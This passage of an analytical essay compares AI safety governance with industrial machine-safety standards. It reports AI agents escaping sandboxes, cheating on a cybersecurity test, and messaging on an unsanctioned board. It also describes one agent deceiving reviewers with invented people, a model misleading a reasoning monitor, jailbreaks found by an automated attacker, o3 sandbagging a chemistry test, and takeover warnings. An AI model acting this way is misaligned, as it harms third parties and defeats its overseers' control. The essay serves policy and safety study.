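Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline with a link in it, and the model never sees the page behind the link. To be sure of never helping a phisher, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so to be sure of never helping one, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

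Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still want red-teamers to attack models, mainly for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead that work, because a company has little reason to look for an attack it cannot prevent. They allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their argument is mostly about misuse, and they consider it weaker for accidents.

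Some of this argument is now out of date. A model working as an agent may now write the email, build the page behind the link and send the message, so it has much more of the context than a chatbot did in 2024, though a careful criminal can still divide the job among several accounts. The advice to defend elsewhere also works only where another defense exists. Email scanners have existed for decades, but nothing comparable catches a new virus before it infects people.

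A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements for or against either approach are unhelpful. This seems right, and it matches what robot engineers do. ISO 10218 still has a Part 1 for the robot itself, because some faults, such as an unreliable emergency stop, are dangerous in any application.

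McDermid and colleagues restated the case for judging safety in context in 2025, in the language of safety engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car for a particular "operational design domain", meaning the road layouts, speed limits and weather it is meant to drive in. This is "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", about dangers not tied to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

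A general-purpose model has no design domain until somebody gives it one, and a narrow domain can remove most of the danger. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the blogger jsnover imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model inside is, the system can only give one of those two answers. This is true as long as the restriction holds, but OpenAI had also meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

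Most real applications fall somewhere between those two. A bank, for instance, might use one model for three jobs:

| Job | Tools and access | Users | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about opening hours | One public web page | Anyone | A customer makes a wasted trip |
| Handling refunds | Customer accounts and the power to pay out money | Customers, including dishonest ones | Someone tricks the model into paying or into revealing another customer's details |
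| Looking for flaws in the bank's software | Permission to run code on the internal network, with some misuse filters relaxed | A few security staff | The model damages a live system or attacks one outside the bank |

The model has the same capabilities in all three rows, so a policy based only on capability would treat the rows alike. An assessor who followed the robot engineer's steps would ask for very different safeguards. The first job needs hardly any. For the second, the bank could let the model issue refunds of up to 50 euros and have an employee approve anything larger. The third needs a sealed-off network and close monitoring.

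This approach does not cover some dangers. A thief who copies the model's weights escapes the bank's refund limit and everything else in the table, and the bank cannot tell whether the model has a hidden tendency to deceive. The bank knows its customers and its network, and the developer knows the model. Robot makers and integrators divide the work in much the same way, and that division is probably the most useful thing AI companies could copy from them here.

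### Why Anthropic moved from lists to arguments

Developers still have to decide how to protect models whose uses they cannot list. In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the tests it had specified in advance and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to describe results more than particular controls.

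The revisions of March 2025 and February 2026 went further in the same direction. Anthropic had found that thresholds do not fall into discrete levels and that lists of controls for future capabilities were "overly rigid". The policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers it should cover. Anthropic keeps the term ASL only for protections it already has. It admits the drawback that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

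Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is franker about what went wrong with the old requirements in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post published the same day as the new policy. He also describes one that succeeded, which was to make models hard to jailbreak on biological weapons. This took work from many departments, which had to build filters into the product, deal with annoyed customers and agree on exemptions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed it without a public requirement to point to.

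The security requirements had more mixed results. They led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes the weights harder to steal, but perhaps too little into dull, general security. People understood the next levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

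This also affected testing, because Anthropic's own policy would have required a pause if it had declared a model over the line. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to call safeguards adequate, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable.

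Anthropic's new Risk Reports resemble safety cases, but they describe the risk, whatever it turns out to be, instead of trying to show that a system meets a standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier because an unwelcome finding no longer triggers a pause, but it also means Anthropic could report a high risk and carry on. If its justification relied heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the report.

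### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI wants the safety argument made earlier, before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

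The documentation covers three technical layers, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

- **Training.** Staff and automated tools look for faulty exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior.
- **Containment.** The company protects both the sandboxes and the research systems that run them, attacks them regularly to find gaps, and keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
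- **Monitoring.** Detectors have to catch known kinds of misbehavior reliably. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Someone from outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. OpenAI also needs to have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new hole in a sandbox.

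After a serious incident, researchers would rerun parts of the training with changes to find what caused the behavior, and OpenAI would publish the findings once the investigation ended. When the guidelines came out, OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

The dissent report is a particularly good idea. People who have spent months on a model will notice the evidence in its favor, and someone whose job is to disagree may notice evidence they miss. But the critic and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the model.

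### Are arguments easier to bend?

Checking whether a robot has exceeded its speed limit takes no judgment, but whoever writes a safety argument chooses which evidence to include and how much doubt to admit. GovAI raises this concern about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, and the policy requires outside review of them only in narrow circumstances. GovAI calls this "grading its own homework". It also points out that the old policy promised an affirmative case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy recommends a strong argument to the whole industry but does not promise one from Anthropic.

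*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects reviewers to fall back on "unprincipled judgements" while everyone around them wants to continue, and companies to carry on as before, now with official approval. Westover adds that vague standards make favoritism easy, and would prefer blunt rules for now, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research or capping the computing power spent on it.

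Westover also objects that a safety case required only before deployment comes too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply during training. They do less about the theft of research ideas, which could help a rival build a dangerous model even if OpenAI never released one.

Karnofsky's experience is the best reply to the general objection. Anthropic's old thresholds looked fixed, but the pressure shifted to deciding whether a model had crossed them. GovAI accepts much of this. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the escape clause about competitors, it would have had a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but became more positive, particularly because its public safety goals and Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent. On balance, they also prefer honesty about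 constraints to a promise that nobody will keep.

In a discussion of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Others said they had taken the promise seriously, and one said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change a great deal, and that he had seen few specific examples of such promises or decisions.

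The critics are right about the broken promise, but it also weakens the case for fixed limits in a voluntary policy. A robot's force limit is hard to evade because the manufacturer cannot rewrite it and a second engineer with a force gauge will get roughly the same reading. Anthropic could rewrite its thresholds, and outsiders had no comparable way to check them. An argument that outside reviewers could reject might well constrain a company more than a threshold that the company wrote, interpreted and could delete.

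### Fixed limits inside the assessment

When ISO shifted its focus to applications, it kept the force and pressure limits and made them part of the assessment. An integrator can argue that the arm will never reach anyone's head, or that nothing behind the worker could trap a hand. Once the assessment has settled such questions, a table sets the permitted force and the formula sets the speed. The integrator cannot get a higher limit by arguing that the workers in a particular factory can tolerate more force. The figures in the table draw on a University of Mainz study that tested 100 people at 29 places on the body, according to Control Design.

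An AI safety case could include fixed limits in the same way, such as the bank's 50-euro refund cap or OpenAI's rule that an unanswered alert stops the training run. An auditor can check either from the records, whether or not the rest of the argument is persuasive. But both limit what happens around the model. A developer who argues that the model itself knows too little virology to be dangerous has no table of permitted values to consult.

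## Fourth view: a system that acts cannot be guarded like a machine

An auditor who checks a bank's refund cap cannot tell from the records how likely the cap is to fail. Engineers who build machine guards can estimate the expected rate of dangerous failures per hour, but on the fourth view, nobody can honestly do the same for an AI safeguard. People attack a model's filters on purpose, and in 2026 several models went past their restrictions to finish a task, whereas a robot arm does not look for gaps in its fence.

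### How dependable a guard has to be

Take a robot that welds car doors in a fenced cell, with an interlocked gate through which an operator loads parts. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer begins by assuming that the interlock has failed. In the example that IDEC gives, somebody opens a guard door and the hazard inside does not stop. The designer then answers three questions, which the Italian safety site Certifico shows in a chart called the risk graph:

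- How bad would the injury be? A slight injury normally heals. A serious one normally does not, or it kills.
- How often, or for how long, are people exposed to the hazard?
- Could the person avoid the harm, or is that scarcely possible?

Each question has two possible answers, and each of the eight combinations leads to a performance level from a to e. The level starts at a and goes up by two if the injury would be serious, by one if exposure is frequent or long, and by one if the person could hardly avoid the harm.

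The welding arm could crush someone's chest, which raises the interlock's required level from a to c. The operator opens the gate every few minutes, which raises it to d. If the arm starts slowly and in plain view, the operator can probably step back, and the required level stays at d. If the arm can swing round from behind at full speed, the required level is e.

Level d is also the default for this kind of stop in the 2025 robot standard. According to IBF Solutions, the earlier edition required level d for all safety-related control functions, while the new one sets a default for each function and requires only level c for the emergency stop. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment, which involves more paperwork.

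Each level stands for a range of failure rates:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | About 1 year |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years |

A welding cell that runs two shifts, or about 4,000 hours a year, would therefore average at most 0.004 dangerous interlock failures a year, or one every 250 years. A manufacturer with a thousand such cells in use should still expect up to four failures a year. After a failure, nobody gets hurt until someone opens the gate while the arm is moving, which would happen soon at this gate.

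Engineers can't wait 250 years to check, so they calculate the rate from the failure records of the parts, how well the system tests itself, and whether a second part can take over. Suppose a door switch fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, so it has about a 1% chance of failing in any year. With two independent switches and a yearly inspection, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times lower than for one switch. But a second guard helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If 2% of failures affect both switches, perhaps because water gets into their shared housing, that adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, twice as much as the independent failures.

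These calculations rest on a lot of experience. A handbook from IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, works through numerous examples, from electromechanical switches to programmable electronics. But in a draft technical report on reliability models for ISO 13849, ISO notes that the models assume constant failure rates and leaves users to verify that this holds for their own system.

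### Stopping time decides where the guard goes

A guard can work perfectly and still act too late. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams across an opening, and it stops the machine when a hand breaks a beam. The machine needs a moment to come to rest, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that the hand cannot get there first. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C.

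K is the speed of the approaching hand or body. T is the total time from when a beam is broken to when the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach between the beams before it breaks one. For curtains with finely spaced beams, Datalogic's *PHOTOELECTRIC DEVICES FOR SAFETY* gives K as 2,000 millimetres per second and C as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the curtain's resolution, the size in millimetres of the smallest object that will always break a beam.

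The sensor maker Dadisick works through a 30 mm curtain that responds in 15 milliseconds, on a machine that stops in 150:

2,000 × 0.165 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 330 + 128 = 458 mm.

If the brakes wear until the machine takes 300 milliseconds to stop, the same calculation gives 758 mm. When the result is above 500 mm, the rule permits a second calculation at 1,600 millimetres per second. This gives 632 mm, so the factory has to move the curtain back by about 17 centimetres or repair the brakes. Siemens tells users to add at least 10% to the machine's response time.

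The approach speeds have worked in practice, but the standard does not consider people who run, jump or fall towards a machine (ISO, 2010). Even for machines, the calculation depends on how people behave, and it works because most people near a machine are not trying to reach it before the light curtain can stop it.

### When somebody looks for the gap

An AI filter can start failing for many people because one person discovered how to get past it, which does not happen with a door switch on a machine. Suppose a filter lets through one in 10,000 randomly worded requests for help with a weapon. A person who asks once will almost certainly fail, but someone whose software tries 10,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9999^10,000). That person can then reuse the wording and publish it, and the filter will fail nearly every time for everyone who knows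 it until the company repairs the filter.

Adding layers helps less than it seems to, for the same reason as with the wet switches. A company may use refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, but wording that disguises the subject well enough to get past one may get past all three.

A model that works alone for hours adds a hazard beyond outside attackers, because a restriction may block the result that its training rewards. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton explained this worry at a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped make these models possible. Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* their argument that such training rewards a high score, and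 that models learn to get the score in ways nobody intended. Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in control and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

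Christiano also said, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He would slow down now and train no bigger models until developers have built the means to slow down later. He warned that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and create confusion about who was causing the trouble, which would delay any government that tried to shut it down. In the distance rule, such a system could lengthen T, as worn brakes do, but an engineer can measure brake wear and allow for it.

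Neither was talking about machine standards, and the three-year forecast is a personal judgment that others dispute. The narrower claim that a model may bypass a restriction to finish its task no longer depends on a forecast.

### The break-ins of 2026

The largest incident was at Hugging Face in July. METR investigated it independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

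OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were searching other companies' systems for the answers to a cybersecurity test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but some kept hacking because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

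Anthropic has disclosed four cases, involving four models and seven test runs, in which Claude got into real outside systems. Each prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic worries most about the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning during that case, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

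The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope.

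### A failed enclosure, or the model's own conduct?

All three organizations blamed both, in different proportions:

| Incident | What went wrong with the enclosure | What went wrong with the models' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents got out of a tested sandbox through flaws that nobody had known about. The protections and monitors OpenAI used elsewhere were not running | The agents cheated for a better score, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another |
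| Anthropic's four cases | A misconfiguration left the tests connected to the internet | The models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on ("biased reasoning") and took harmful actions to finish the task ("recklessness") |
| AISI's test | There was no escape. AISI had allowed internet access and had no monitoring built to watch the test live. Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | The agents pursued the goal persistently, and one deceived people although nobody had told it to |

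On July 30, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. For the full assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making a simulation less plausible hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

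AISI went through a similar second stage. In October, AISI (2026) examined alignment as a separate contributor to its incident, but maintained that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

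Some security specialists put less weight on the models' part. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, writing about OpenAI's case and then Anthropic's, calls the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* concludes that cybersecurity fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes its own cases would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

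McKerchar has a point, and the three incidents do not support the fourth view equally. AISI left the gate open on purpose, and in Anthropic's cases it was open by mistake, so none of these cases shows a model defeating a sound enclosure. Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier that engineers had tested and trusted, and no monitor was watching when they did. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

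The better evidence for the fourth view comes from Anthropic's tests of new monitors on the old transcripts. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A robot arm can't influence a light curtain's detection of a hand in this way. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behavior reliably, so the weakness is in one kind of guard, but developers rely on that kind a good deal.

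OpenAI slowed down in August partly because Astra might have crossed a capability threshold, but it later held back a model because of its conduct. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal. A policy based only on capability levels would have given OpenAI no reason to stop, since it had already released an Astra model rated Critical. A press that starts by itself likewise fails a machine inspection, even if it is weak.

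### Workers who defeat guards, and faults in the design

Machine engineers can reply that they have always had to deal with people who interfere with safeguards. Workers tape over sensors, wedge gates open and keep a spare magnet to defeat the door switch. A survey published by the German accident insurers in 2006 estimated that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. Their motives were mostly ordinary, such as a guard that slowed them down or kept them from seeing what they were doing while setting up the machine.

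ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, has the designer ask whether a worker can do each task with the guard in place and what the worker would gain by defeating it. If a fitter has to watch the tool at close range, the designer may add a slow setup mode that works with the gate open. The designer makes the interlock harder to defeat only after addressing the motive, for example by hiding the switch or pairing it with a coded key. The 2025 robot standard applies the same thinking on a small scale. IBF Solutions reports that the standard now requires a safe "normal stop", partly so that workers stop using the emergency button to end their shift.

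This transfers to AI better than one might expect. OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they had no accepted way to give up. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for spotting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which removes one reason to get past the guard. This will not be enough alone, because AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

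Engineers can also answer the complaint about constant failure rates. A software fault produces the same wrong result whenever it gets the same input, in every copy of the product, rather than appearing through wear or at random. ISO 13849-1 covers such systematic failures in a separate clause. Engineers control them through reviews, tests and documentation rather than calculating an hourly rate for them, and these measures become stricter at higher performance levels.

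That is a good reply, but it concedes the most important point here. Nearly all AI safeguards are software or trained models, so nearly all their failures would count as systematic. AI developers could adopt the engineers' discipline and still be unable to give a figure for how reliable their safeguards are. Roughly 700 agents working at once also differ from a worker with a magnet, who defeats one gate in one factory when it happens to be in the way.

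### Attacking the guards on purpose

If attackers adapt, developers can test their safeguards with stronger attackers. Anthropic has built an automated attacker from Claude, called Anvil, and compared it with human testers. In a bug bounty on Anthropic's biosecurity filters, the testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than they did in 23 of 24 test combinations and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported in October that Anvil needed less than 48 hours.

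Anvil also broke the cybersecurity safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In a test of whether a model would leak its private reasoning, Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while a human expert had needed about 102,200.

These results reflect badly on the safeguards, since the bug bounty alone would have suggested much stronger filters. But they are encouraging for safeguard testing, because a company that can attack its own filters in two days can do so after every change and record whether a jailbreak that beats one layer also beats the next. That would replace the guess about common causes with a measurement. The measurement would hold only for attackers no better than Anvil, though, and outsiders will have similar tools before long. It would also provide little evidence about what a model does when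 nobody is attacking it.

### How far an agent gets before it stops

OpenAI has published enough about its monitoring to try applying the distance rule to AI. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and halting a research model takes 35 seconds, so T is about an hour. The halt itself accounts for roughly 1% of that. AISI's response took about as long, and every run was terminated within an hour of the alert.

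An hour would have been short enough in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but it may be too long in the next one. If Anvil can get through a set of cybersecurity safeguards in half an hour, a capable agent might do real damage before two rounds of human review are over. This is presumably why OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully autonomous in severe cases.

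People can also take far longer than the rule expects. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not realize what this meant. T has no upper limit for a copy of the model that has left the company's computers.

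OpenAI has no value for K, the approach speed. A hand's speed stays at about two metres per second from year to year, but the speed at which an agent can find and exploit a weakness rises with each generation of models. A developer would have to measure it again for every new model, then either shorten the stopping time to match or give the model less access, which is the equivalent of moving the curtain back.

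### What a failure rate would require

A developer who wanted to state a failure rate would have to specify the conditions and whether the rate was per request, per hour of an agent's work, or per week of attack by a skilled team. In AISI's exercise, with filters off and the internet open, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during its cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, so no single figure could cover both setups.

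The amount of testing needed to demonstrate level d, at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, is less of an obstacle than it looks. If a system has run for some time without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by that time. A developer would therefore need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a single machine 342 years but ten thousand copies of a model less than two weeks. However, identical copies share their weaknesses, so three million hours on familiar tasks could easily miss an impossible task or a clever wording that makes every copy fail. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

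A prediction checked by outsiders would settle the matter. Before release, a company would publish how often it expects a safeguard to fail, against what kind of attacker and with which tools connected. Outsiders with access to the logs would count the failures in real use over the following months. If the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real rate for several models in a row, while attackers kept trying, it would be reasonable to give AI safeguards something like a performance level. If the discovery of a single new attack repeatedly pushed the real rate to a hundred times the forecast, such a rating would not be reasonable, and developers would have to rely more on isolation and on limiting what a model can reach.

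Counting the failures would also require finding them. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access, and did not discover a fourth incident there, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

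## Whether capability can be measured as energy can

A laser pointer whose circuit supplies at most 0.1 watts cannot emit a steady beam of more than 0.1 watts. Nobody has to test the pointer to know this, because no device gives out more energy than goes into it. The figure is only an upper bound, and the real output may be far lower.

A test of an AI model gives a lower bound on what the model can do. If it fails to break into a well-protected browser, the testers learn only that it failed with their instructions, tools and time limit. Somebody else may succeed with the same model next week. This is a problem for all four views, because anyone who assigns a class, sets a cap, argues a safety case or forecasts a failure rate would like to know the most a model could do.

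### Testing a laser at its worst

The power supply gives only a very loose upper bound on the beam's power. Judged by its 0.1-watt supply, the pointer would be in Class 3B, though it may emit only 1 milliwatt, so the maker measures the beam. The American rules, in eCFR's *§ 1040.10 Laser products*, are designed to make the measured result as high as possible. The tester sets the controls to give the most light, puts the detector where it picks up the most, and includes the moments when the laser is switched on and off. The test must also allow for measurement errors and for any increase in emission as the laser ages, because the limits apply for the product's whole useful life.

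A laser's class under the international standard also depends on possible faults. Schulmeister (2013), in *Risk analysis relevant for laser products under IEC 60825-1*, gives the example of a product that emits 1 mW and would normally be in Class 2. If an electronic fault could send too much current through the laser diode, and nothing monitors the output, the product may belong in Class 3B even though it never exceeds 1 mW when it works properly. The rule covers any single fault that is "reasonably foreseeable", but the standard doesn't specify how probable such a fault must be, so even classifying a laser requires some judgment from engineers.

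The 2025 robot standard takes a similar approach with Class I, its category for arms too weak to pose a significant hazard. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American standards body, lists the test for the arm's maximum force among the main changes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the maker must use the most the arm could do, without counting software or safety functions that limit it. Testers weigh the moving parts and measure how hard the arm can clamp, both downwards and sideways.

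Ferraro and colleagues found that the standard does not clearly define clamping force and gives the test's minimum contact area as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another. The permitted 50 newtons would produce a pressure of 100 N/cm² on the smaller area and 50 N/cm² on the larger. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about the pressure by a factor of two until the committee corrects the text.

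### What a failed test leaves open

AI testers are also looking for a maximum. If p(e) is how well a model does a task when someone uses it in a particular way e, the ability that matters for safety is

C = the highest p(e) over every possible e,

where e includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training. Testers try some of these ways, and their best result is either C or something below it. (It can be too high if the model cheated or had seen the answers, which is why OpenAI built a fresh test for Astra.) A laser has a few controls, and a technician can try them all in an afternoon. A model's controls include every text that anybody could type into it.

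When Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy, it reported that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

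Anthropic sensibly applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case to outsiders weak. It had no measurement like the one a factory inspector can show a manufacturer, such as a reading of 60 newtons where the limit is 50.

Engineers usually deal with an uncertain measurement by adding a margin. Anthropic had one until October 2024: its sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger point. The unit was effective compute, which is training computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the example that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses to define a doubled pace of progress, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate a factor of six lasts

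ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years,

or about ten months, and at the doubled pace it lasts five.

People can also use up the margin without training a new model. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tools and light retraining in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have.

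A crane designer can use a safety factor because the strain on a cable rises in a known way with the load. Nobody knew how much six times the compute would add to a model's skill with pathogens, which is roughly why Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. It now relies on informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change test results, and testers are supposed to try as hard as attackers would. This is more honest than using a number without a basis, but it gives outsiders no fixed margin to check.

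### Testers who try too little and models that hold back

Testers often stop before they find an ability or weakness that is already there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated attacker needed less than two days to outdo 430 hours of work by bug bounty hunters.

Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research described a case in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a document stating that a model would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on a chemistry test. In its written reasoning, o3 concluded that it should get some answers wrong. The setting was artificial, but a developer creates a similar incentive when it tests for dangerous capabilities and withholds models that score too high.

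In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI tested whether evaluators could detect models that hide their ability. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Changing the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden ability, but a little training did, sometimes with a single correct example of the task. This training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back. That matters less to a safety tester than to someone trying to identify sandbagging, because the safety tester needs the higher score.

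A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) tested models on 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In AISI's October 2026 replay of its hacking exercise, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 had and more often said that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether they were better behaved or had recognized the exercise as a test.

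Machines can also be designed to cheat in tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. This worked because exhaust gas is as easy to recognize on a road as in a laboratory. An AI developer can likewise monitor what its models do in real use, but it wants to detect the most dangerous abilities before anyone uses them.

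### Training compute

A measure that does not depend on a model's test performance would avoid these problems, and laws already use one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, as a laser designer can calculate power. The usual rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights) and each token of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took roughly

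6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

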